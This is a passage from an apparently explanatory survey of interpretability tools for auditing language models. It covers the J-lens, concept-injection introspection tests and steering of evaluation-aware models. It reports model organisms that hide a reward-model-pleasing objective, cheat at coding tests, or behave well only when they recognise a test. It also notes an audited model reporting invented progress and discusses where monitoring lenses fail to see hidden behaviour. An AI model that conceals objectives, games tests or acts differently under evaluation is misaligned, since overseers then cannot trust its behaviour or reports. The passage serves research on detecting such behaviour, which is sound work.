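Real models are not linear, so the derivatives differ from text to text. Suppose a prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Strengthening the idea of a spider there makes the model more likely to write "eight", while in a text about garden pests it makes "spider" more likely. Averaging the derivatives over many unrelated texts mostly removes the link to "eight" and keeps the link to "spider". Gurnee and colleagues average them because they want only the words that an activation tends to make the model write across contexts.

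Including later positions matters because a model often computes information before using it. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. On reading "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves the fact that he played basketball, but "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, so a lens that considers only the next token is unlikely to show it. Nanda notes that when Gurnee and colleagues restricted the J-lens to the present token, it did only slightly better than the logit lens in their tests.

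The tuned lens also has one matrix per layer, but it is trained to predict the model's final output, so it can pick up any correlation between that output and an early activation. In one example, the model has to identify Mars as an intermediate step to answer "red". The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the network and mostly misses "Mars". The logit lens shows both "Mars" and "red", but before 58% depth it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

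The same pattern appears in an open model. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on Hugging Face's website, applies both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. With the logit lens, "spider" becomes visible only after layer 26.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six kinds of task with a known intermediate idea that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these ideas more reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step factual questions and word association, and large on the other four, which included order of operations in arithmetic and rhyme planning in poetry. To check whether the model used what the lens showed, they removed each lens's direction for the intermediate idea from the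 activations. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction disturbed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

Building the lens requires the weights, because the derivatives come from running the network's calculation in reverse. For Llama 3 70B, each text would take 8,192 of these backward passes, one for each number in the final vector, and each layer's matrix would hold about 67 million entries. Many laboratories can afford this. Ten texts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses, and Nanda's group used four texts to fit one to Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion parameters, in about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

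### "Reward" and "bias" on unrelated questions

Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens on the model from the auditing game and on a baseline trained without the hidden objective. They used three kinds of prompt. Some were unrelated to the model's biases, such as "What is 17 times 23?" Some touched on a bias, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, to which the auditing-game model tends to add chocolate. Others asked the model about itself. The researchers applied the lens at the start of the response and checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 tokens in the middle layers.

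Both words appeared consistently in the bias-pleasing model for all three kinds of prompt. The counts were highest for prompts that touched on a bias but still substantial for neutral ones. Neither word appeared in the baseline on any prompt. The logit lens showed neither word when applied to the bias-pleasing model at the same positions.

This is a better result than any the logit lens achieved on the Taboo models, where the secret word mostly disappeared unless the prompt called for it, whereas here a sum was enough of a prompt. Both lenses were applied to the same activations, and the logit lens found nothing because it decoded them badly. The J-lens could miss something for the same reason, so a readout with nothing suspicious in it doesn't prove that the model has nothing to hide.

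### Deception words on coding prompts

The second test used a model organism from MacDiarmid and colleagues that cheats at programming tasks. Cheating of this kind is called reward hacking, and one form of it is to make the tests pass without solving the problem. The organism's training had several stages, which gave Gurnee and colleagues four saved versions to compare:

- a clean baseline
- a version trained on synthetic documents that describe particular ways of cheating
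- the same model after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat and became misaligned more broadly
- a last version after safety training, which only partly removed the misbehaviour

The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test the code had to pass. They then counted how often words from a fixed list, including "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden", reached the top ten in the middle layers. They counted at three places in the text: the colon after "Assistant", the word "I" when they prefilled it as the first word of the response, and the first 20 tokens the model wrote by itself.

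One prompt asked for a program to check credit card numbers. At the prefilled "I", the baseline's readout included words such as "code", "request" and "prompt". In the other three versions, "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" dominated. Across all 40 prompts, the baseline showed essentially none of the listed words at that position, while the other versions showed many. The signal was weaker in text the model wrote itself.

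The second version already showed a substantial signal, although it had been trained only on documents about cheating and had not yet been through the reinforcement learning that taught it to cheat. The lens may therefore be detecting the subject of the documents rather than a disposition to act on them, and training on a narrow set of documents is known to leave such traces. The signal grew when the model learned to cheat and shrank after safety training, so it seems to track the behaviour to some extent. But an investigator could not tell from a high count whether a model cheats or has only been trained on many documents about cheating.

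The choice of prompts also mattered. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no signal in any of the four versions, which is consistent with the misbehaviour being specific to coding. An investigator who tested only ordinary conversation would have found nothing wrong with any of the four.

### Reading the lists without knowing the answer

In both tests, the researchers knew what was wrong with the model and counted words they expected to see. Someone who did not know would have had to read a much longer list. Gurnee and colleagues sample 25 evenly spaced layers, about 14 of which fall in the middle range where readouts make sense. With 25 tokens from each of those 14, a single position gives about 350 entries, many of them repeats.

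The deception words "fraud" and "secretly" would probably have stood out anyway at the top of the list for a routine programming request, but "reward" and "bias" are easier to miss. Most of the top entries around them were words such as "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", which you would expect at the start of any chatbot's answer, and "bias" might suggest a model trained to avoid prejudice. Comparing the list with the baseline's would make both words stand out, but an outsider will rarely have a second model that went through the same training except for the hidden objective. Even an investigator who noticed the words would still have to infer from two nouns that the model secretly caters to its graders' faults.

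An experiment with automated auditors comes closer to testing this. Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI investigator J-lens readouts from six transcripts and asked it to assess specific claims about what the model was representing. Another investigator used natural-language autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe activations in sentences. The two did about equally well on four of the six cases. On a reward-hacking case, the J-lens investigator scored 4.5 and the other 10.0. Although the lens had returned "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", the J-lens investigator called its own evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive". The comparison favours the autoencoders, because the researchers used autoencoder output to decide the right answers.

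Whether the lens appears to work can also depend on which words are counted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports attempts to predict from J-lens readouts whether a model would later write a particular marker. On an accuracy measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, Anthropic's readout reached a median of 0.531 across four benchmarks, and one based on an extended word list reached 0.717. On one of the four, even the extended list was no better than chance.

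In other cases, however, the lens suggested an explanation that nobody had thought of. In one of Anthropic's audits, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress instead. At a position inside the fake results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which suggests that the model had taken them for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate it). Nanda writes that this explanation would not have occurred to him on first reading.

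Nanda was also very impressed by the "reward" and "bias" result, since finding that objective had taken many researchers a while. He is unsure how far it would carry over to real models, though, because training a model organism can leave it representing its narrow subject all the time. The deception words did not particularly impress him, because he suspects that such broad misalignment is easy to detect. He judges the J-lens "clearly useful as a hypothesis generation tool" but less useful for confirming hypotheses, and he expects many false positives. His assessment seems right. Gurnee and colleagues propose the lens as a screening tool, which needs a known false positive rate, and each test had only one clean baseline, too few to estimate that rate.

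### What the lens leaves out

Like the logit lens, the J-lens has one direction per token, so it can name only ideas that a single token can express. "Prompt injection" comes out as two separate tokens, which the reader has to put together. "Blackmail" has no direction in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied. They describe extensions for longer words and phrases, and suspect these extensions can be improved. The output is also an unordered collection. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates the three, and a list with "user", "deceive" and "refuse" would not show who was deceiving whom.

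In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to decode them. In the last few layers, the lens mainly shows the next token. Some lists from the middle layers also make no sense to the researchers, who have not measured how often this happens.

More seriously, the lens covers only a small part of what a model represents. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from up to about 25 J-lens directions at a time, those directions never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The lens seems to capture what the model can report and reason with flexibly. In one experiment, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the J-lens direction for Spanish with the one for French. When asked to name a famous author in the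 passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in good Spanish when asked, so it must have kept track of the language in some other form.

A hidden behaviour could work the same way. If training has reinforced it until it is automatic, the model may carry it out without using anything the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility and do not claim that watching these directions would be enough to monitor a model. A backdoor that responds to a fixed trigger with a fixed output could plausibly be automatic in this way, since it requires no deliberation.

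### What outsiders can check

All the auditing results above come from Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two model organisms. Nobody outside the company can compute a Jacobian for these models, see the words that the published examples leave out, or try the lens on other prompts. But Anthropic has published its code and the prompts, so anyone can apply the method to an open model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

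Nanda's replication, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, used the open Qwen 3.6 27B and a lens fitted on 25 texts. The results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated. Swapping one idea for another had a weak effect on what the model reported, and telling the model to think about something had a moderate effect on the readout. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda attributes to possible mistakes by his group or to a weaker model. On multi-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate idea worked less well than swapping the answer directly, so the test could not show that the model was using the intermediate idea. These experiments support the claim that the lens reveals some of the processing that a model leaves out of its output, but they did not test whether the lens finds hidden objectives.

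The same group did make an unexpected finding in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that each encode a whole phrase. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" kept appearing in the lens after ambiguous text, such as a line of verse or a crossword clue. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda calls the finding preliminary, but it is an example of a lens on an open model revealing an idea that no one had listed in advance.

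In other work on open models, the J-lens has a smaller advantage over the logit lens than the Claude results suggest. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares how well the two lenses detect words that Minerva-7B represents but suppresses. In the middle-to-late layers, the J-lens detected them on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and used both lenses to decode how its activations had changed. The J-lens ranked the telltale words higher than the logit lens did for some backdoors, but not for one that made the model comply with harmful requests. Their score also needs a target word chosen in advance, and they point out that a real auditor does not have one.

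In a test on GPT-2, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smallest version, and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. This matters less because Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three lenses at predicting Claude's next token. They regard that as a strength, since they want to see the model's unspoken steps rather than its output. The J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead, which is harder to explain because the method is built on future effects. But the plain logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the larger of the two versions has only 355 million parameters.

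The underlying directions seem to be real in other small models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that, for at least 92% of words in 18 of 19 models ranging from 410 million to 14 billion parameters, adding a word's J-lens direction halfway through the network made that word the top candidate. This confirms that the directions push a model's output as the theory predicts, but not that a hidden aim will appear along them.

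Whether a lens reveals a model's aim may depend as much on how the developer instilled the aim as on which lens is used. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small open models with three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, and measured how much probability each lens gave to words related to the quirk. The scores differed widely between methods, and for both lenses they tended to be lower for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. The judge that picked out the related words knew the quirk, so even the high scores do not show that someone who didn't know it would have found it. This evidence suggests that we can infer little from Anthropic's success with one bias-pleasing model about a model that acquired the same aim in another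 way.

Outsiders can test this. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released an open model that exploits reward-model biases and conceals it, along with its datasets (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Anyone can fit a J-lens to this model and check whether "reward" and "bias" appear in the readouts when it does a sum. A harder test would mix its readouts with those of several clean models and ask people who know nothing about the experiment which model has a hidden objective and what that objective is.

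## Concept injection: can a model detect a steering vector?

A lens only reads a model's activations, but anyone who runs an open model can also change them. Since 2025, researchers have done this to test whether models can detect anything about their own internal states. They inject a concept into the activations, ask the model whether it notices anything unusual, and compare its answer with the concept they injected. If a model could reliably report injected concepts, it might also be able to report contents that no lens has decoded. Open models do register some injected concepts, often while answering that they detect nothing. However, the experiments give little reason to expect that models would also register a hidden objective.

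### Building and adding a steering vector

To build a steering vector, a researcher runs two sets of prompts through the model, one that involves a concept and one that does not, and records the activations at one layer. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean activation on prompts with the concept − mean activation on contrasting prompts

Whatever the two sets share, such as the format of the prompt, mostly cancels out. To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model processes some other text:

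h' = h + a v

The number a sets the strength of the steering, and a negative a steers the model away from the concept. Turner and colleagues introduced this kind of steering in 2023 using single pairs of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Later that year, Panickssery and colleagues averaged over many pairs, which removes more of the details specific to any one prompt.

The toy vocabulary from the logit lens example, with the unembedding rows (1, 1) for "gold", (1, 0) for "metal" and (0, -1) for "this", shows the effect. Suppose two prompts about gold give the activations (2, 1) and (0, 3), which average (1, 2), and two neutral prompts give (2, -1) and (0, 1), which average (1, 0). Then v = (0, 2). If the model's activation on a new text is (1, -2), steering changes its output as follows:

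| Strength a | Steered activation | Probability of "gold" | Probability of "this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, -2) | 4% | 71% |
| 0.25 | (1, -1.5) | 8% | 57% |
| 1.5 | (1, 1) | 71% | 4% |
| 4 | (1, 6) | over 99% | under 0.1% |

At 0.25 the model most often writes what it would have written anyway. At 4 it writes "gold" almost regardless of the prompt.

Real models go through similar stages as the vector gets stronger. A weak vector barely changes the text, and a moderate one changes the subject while the sentences stay fluent. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, Vogel (2025) steered Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a vector for "cat" and asked what it was thinking about. The model praised cats as beloved and independent pets. A vector that is too strong stops the model from responding sensibly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) found that a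 strong "vegetables" vector made Claude say "fruits and vegetables are good for me" instead of answering, and that stronger vectors often produced garbled text.

The researcher also has to choose the layer and the token positions. Injecting a concept in a late layer leaves the model few layers in which to process it, and Lindsey found that this sometimes made Claude mention the concept without showing any sign of noticing it. Injection strengths are hard to compare between papers because researchers scale their vectors differently. Some add the raw difference, some first scale it to length 1, and others set the strength relative to the length of the activation.

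### Lindsey's experiment

Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, built vectors for 50 words, including "dust", "poetry" and "bread". For each word, he recorded Claude's activation just before it answered "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

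Steering began just before the question and continued while the model answered. Because steering makes a model write about the concept, the model could infer from its own text that something was wrong. In one response, Claude first denied detecting anything, then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then retracted the denial. Lindsey counted such responses as failures. To succeed, the model had to report noticing an injected thought before mentioning the concept, name the concept correctly and remain coherent.

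Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread through each model, with 50 trials for each combination. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20% of the time at its best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through. Strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. With nothing injected, no production version of Claude reported an injection in 100 trials. Many of the failures were plain denials, but some denials showed the influence of the concept. After an "ocean" injection, one answer was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

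The explanation in the prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that Claude had noticed the concept.

### An open model that answers "no"

Vogel's version of the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B prevents the model from inferring the injection from its own text. A transformer stores vectors for each token it processes, and attention looks up these vectors at later tokens. Vogel steered layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64 only while it processed the first message, which explained the experiment, and a preset reply, which was a pair of brackets. Vogel then removed the steering vector and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in its previous message. The text before the model's answer is identical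 with and without injection, so any difference in the answer can only come from the stored vectors.

The model replied that no thought had been injected. But Vogel had also fixed the first words of the reply, "The answer is", and could read the exact probability that the next word would be "yes". The table gives that probability for four versions of the explanation. A dash means Vogel reported no result.

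| Version of the first message | Nothing injected | "Cat" injected | "Bread" injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 0.15% | 0.52% | 0.19% |
| With a passage arguing that models can introspect | 0.76% | 53% | 20% |
| The same, but wrong about where the injection is | 3.3% | 22% | – |
| With meaningless filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% | – |

With the short explanation, someone who only sampled answers would need thousands to notice the effect. The passage made the effect large, and only a small part of the increase came from the passage's length.

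Vogel also used the logit lens to track the probability of "yes" across the layers, counting several spellings and the Chinese equivalent. The injection stopped at layer 42, but the probability did not start to rise until about layer 46. It then rose in two humps. The first, up to layer 52, occurred only with strong steering and a long prompt. The second, from layer 52 to about layer 60, occurred in every run, though it was weaker in the run with no injection. The probability fell sharply in the last two layers of every run.

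*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), by the same researcher and three others, repeated the work with nine concepts, ten versions of each vector and many more prompts. The gap between runs with and without an injection was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. The last two or three layers then removed most of that gap. With the short explanation, the model's final probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one.

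Anyone with the weights can therefore read a signal that does not appear in the model's output. However, "yes" also rises in clean runs, so the evidence is the difference between two runs of the same text. An investigator who suspects an unknown influence on a model has no clean run to compare.

### How the prompt changes the rates

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues made 24 prompts by combining four descriptions of the intervention with six background options, one of which was no text. They scored each prompt by averaging the probability of "yes" after an injection with the probability of "no" without one, so guessing scores 50%. The accurate description alone scored 50.1%. With the passage about introspection, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one, for a score of about 70%.

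A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" did at least as well, scoring 68% with no background text and 84% with meaningless filler. A false description of the intervention as fine-tuning by the researcher also scored 84% with the passage about introspection. The model evidently could not identify what kind of intervention had taken place.

A prompt that works well on one model can also fail on another. The accurate description with the passage scored 89% on Qwen2.5-72B. On Llama 3.3 70B, adding the same passage reduced the score from 75% to 38%, mainly because 97% of clean runs then produced false reports of an injection. An investigator would have to test each new model with known injections before relying on its answers.

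### Detection rates in other open models

Two groups have run versions of Lindsey's original test, with steering during the answer, on other open models. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, injected 500 concepts into Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both groups exclude incoherent answers from their rates and average over several steering strengths.

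| Model | Layer and strength | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37, strength 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37, strength 4 | 39% | – | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 37, strength 2 | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B before chat training | 37, strengths up to 4 | 40–42% | – | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30, strengths 3.5–6 | 53.9% | – | 0 of 30 |
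| Qwen3-235B | 80, strengths 3.5–6 | 3.6% | 1.3% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30, strengths 7–10 | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70, strengths 7–10 | 4.3% | – | 0 of 50 |

The two largest models had no false alarms, but with only 30 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

Before chat training, Gemma reported an injection equally often whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues traced the change in another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developer has released a copy from each stage of training. Reliable detection first appeared after the stage that trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But chat training also seems to hide some of the ability it creates. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives it to refuse requests, detection rose about sixfold, though this also caused some false alarms.

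They also found features in Gemma's later layers that promote "no" by default, and an injection suppresses these features. Setting them back to their normal level cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The same mechanism could explain why "yes" fades in Qwen's last layers, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tested whether Qwen has it. Lederman and Mahowald saw similar fading in both of their models. Even when the models denied an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without one.

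### Does steering just make "yes" more likely?

A more mundane explanation is that steering disturbs a model and makes it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To test this, researchers usually inject the same vectors and ask questions whose answer is clearly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Lindsey tried 20 such questions on Claude and found no increase in "yes" answers. Vogel tried 16 such questions on Qwen, and injecting "cat" raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.001% to 0.005%.

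In smaller models, apparent detection can be explained entirely by injection making the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and, after correcting for its usual preference for "no", got an apparent detection accuracy of up to 97%. The injection that produced that figure raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 points on questions about injected thoughts and by 3.22 points on factual questions. The two shifts were almost identical across 40 combinations of layer and strength. Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, also concluded that apparent introspection in small open models comes from steering noise.

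Larger models pass the simple control, but harder questions reveal some bias. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts of under 0.2 points on clear-cut questions with the accurate description, and up to 25.8 points on confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With several prompts, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers to the question about injection. A model asked about its own activations may well be unsure too, so some of the effect could come from injection pushing unsure answers towards "yes". But random vectors of the same length raised "yes" by an average of only 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts.

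Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that resemble the injection prompt more closely. At layer 30 and strength 6, 29% of Qwen3-235B's coherent answers agreed that it now felt as though it had hands, and 16% agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, the model reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. At the layers Lederman and Mahowald consider sound, the rate for the real question was still higher than for any control, so bias probably explains much, but not all, of the raw detection rates there.

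Macar and colleagues use geometry to argue against a single "yes" direction. For two concept vectors A and B, the differences A minus B and B minus A point in exactly opposite directions. If detection depended only on how far an injection pushed along one direction, at most one of these differences could trigger it. For pairs of easily detected concepts, both triggered detection in 23% of cases.

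Another solution is to avoid yes-or-no questions. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by guessing, but only for injections in the first few layers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues asked three open models which of ten tokens had received the injection, with "none" as an extra option. Gemma 3 12B was right 66% of the time, Qwen3-4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 44%. When nothing had been injected, they wrongly picked a token in 12%, 11% and 37% of cases, respectively. These scores are also inflated, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in a preliminary round.

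This evidence persuades me-too sceptics only halfway, since a model may notice that something is odd without knowing that anyone has touched its activations.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nothing was injected into the activations. Four open models frequently called these injections too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect anomalies in general, which fits the success of the false description in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment.

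### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Models are worse at naming an injected concept than at detecting that one was injected. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. Lederman and Mahowald take this as a sign that the model detects a disturbance without access to its content. They attribute correct guesses to ordinary steering, which makes the model likely to write the injected word whether or not it has recognised anything.

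Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried to rule out that shortcut. After removing the steering vector, they gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a numbered list of the nine concepts and read the probability of each number at layer 62. The list was in random order, so a tendency to write "truth" would not help the model choose the right number. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would give log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of information, and guessing would give none. The prompt with the accurate description and the passage about introspection gave 1.05 bits, and the best of the 24 prompts gave 1.66.

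Results varied widely between concepts. With the accurate description and the passage, the model picked "programming" in 99.7% of the trials where it was injected, but also in 43% of trials overall. It almost never identified "cats" or "bread", although Vogel's "cat" vector had produced one of the clearest detections. Information about the concept survives in the later layers, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that this may show only that the injected vector persists, not that the model recognises it as an injection.

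Naming may also depend on the model. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tested models that process both images and text, reports that Gemma 3 27B detected and named a concept, without claiming to see it in the image, in 34.7% of trials. Of the models that could be compared, it was the only one that named concepts more often when asked about its thoughts than under steering alone.

### What self-detection offers an outsider

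In all these experiments, the researcher chose the concept and could mark the model's answer right or wrong. Someone who asks a downloaded model about a hidden objective has no known answer to check against. A "no" might mean that there is no objective, that the model cannot detect it, or that its last layers have suppressed the answer. If the answer is "yes" and names an objective, the investigator needs other evidence that it isn't a wrong guess like "apple".

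A hidden objective also differs from an injected vector in that training has made it part of the model's normal computation, which probably makes it harder for the model to notice. A mechanism that responds to departures from normal computation has no obvious reason to respond to it. Models can sometimes describe what training has done to them, though. Lindsey cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. Unlike the Taboo models and Anthropic's bias-pleasing model, those models had not learned to hide what training had taught them.

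An experiment by Vogel comes closer to the outsider's problem. Vogel took a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and built a vector from the difference between its activations and the original model's. Injecting this vector raised the probability of "yes" to the question about injection from 0.8% to 5.3%. Having the misaligned model process the first message before switching back to the original raised it to 6.0%. Vogel reported this as detection, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues no longer interpret it that way. With more prompts and controls, they found average rises for the two methods of only 2.0 and 0.8 points on that question, and of 16.6 and 11.9 points on ambiguous questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

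The findings matter more directly to investigators who use steering to expose or remove a behaviour. They usually assume that the model responds to the concept and not to being steered. That assumption is already doubtful for some open models, and *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) shows that training can make models much better at detecting steering.

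## Steering a model that behaves differently when tested

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well only in the test, which makes the results misleading. Someone who holds the weights can try to steer the model so that it no longer recognises the test, then run the test again and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers have made this work on an open model trained for the purpose, and an experiment on Claude also brought out behaviour that the ordinary test had missed. It is harder to show that steering revealed the behaviour rather than caused it.

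Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. They usually measure it by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which misses any recognition the model doesn't state. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Stated recognition can also hinder evaluation. According to Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often on being tested.

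A small calculation shows what steering is meant to do. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of cases when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises the test in a share r of cases, and steering itself causes misbehaviour in a further share d, the tester sees roughly

observed misbehaviour = (1 − r) × b + d

Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests, never misbehaves when it recognises one, and misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't. The tester sees misbehaviour in 1% of runs. Steering that lowers recognition to 25% and changes nothing else raises this to 15%. But the tester would see the same 15% if the model never misbehaved without steering and steering caused all of the misbehaviour. The method therefore shows how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test only if the steering direction captures recognition of tests and little else, steering does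 not create the bad behaviour, and the recognition is strong enough to find and remove.

### A model that writes type hints when tested

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, by Hua, Qin and colleagues (October 2025), is the main test of the idea. They trained Nvidia's open Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to have a harmless habit that a program can count. The model adds type hints to its Python code when it treats a prompt as part of an evaluation, and mostly leaves them out in deployment, or ordinary use. Type hints are optional notes that state what kind of value a function expects, such as a whole number or a piece of text.

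Hua and colleagues trained the model in two stages, designed to imitate how such behaviour could arise without anyone intending it. They first used synthetic-document fine-tuning, which meant training the model further on invented documents about itself. The documents stated that the model uses type hints in evaluation but not in deployment, and that it treats the involvement of a fictional evaluation company as proof of a test. They then used expert iteration, in which they sampled many answers, kept those with type hints in evaluation settings and trained the model on them. The finished model wrote type hints more often in evaluation than in deployment contexts.

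The researchers built the steering vector from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Adding the vector in the direction of deployment made the model write code as it does in deployment, even when the cue was present.

Hua and colleagues computed the vector on the original Nemotron, before their own training. That model had never learned the rule about type hints, so the vector could not contain it. A vector computed on the trained model might have captured "writes type hints", and subtracting it would then have shown nothing about whether the model recognized that it was being tested. The result is good evidence that the habit depended on a general representation of being evaluated, which existed before the training. A smaller problem remains, because the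 original model may already have written tidier code for evaluators, and the vector would then carry some of that tidiness.

An outsider can copy this procedure when the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a trusted public one. It is less clear what to do when a company's own training produced the test-dependent behaviour, because the company may have released only the finished model or a very early version. Heidari and colleagues compared vectors built from the same 16 pairs at four training stages of two open Olmo 3 models. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the vectors from the three stages after pretraining matched one another at 0.998 or better, but the vector from the pretrained model matched them at only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. A vector from before chat training would therefore point only roughly in the right direction.

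### A vector against a sentence in the prompt

If steering only has the same effect as telling the model that it is not being tested, a tester could try saying so in the prompt, which doesn't require the weights. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues compared the two approaches on their own model organism, made from Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it on 164,470 synthetic documents about X100, a fictional family of models that add § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed nearly all talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the sign. The researchers can use the sign to label each answer without relying on coding tasks or on one company's name.

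They computed their vector from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs, again using the model from before it learned the habit, and added it at six layers. The table shows how often the model wrote the sign on some of the 14 sets of prompts. In every column, the prompt also included a statement that the model belonged to the X100 family.

| Prompts | No steering | Told it is deployed | Told this is not an evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
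|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% | 79.1% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 61.0% | 0.9% | 37.9% |
| SG-Bench (jailbreak attempts) | 19.8% | 15.7% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
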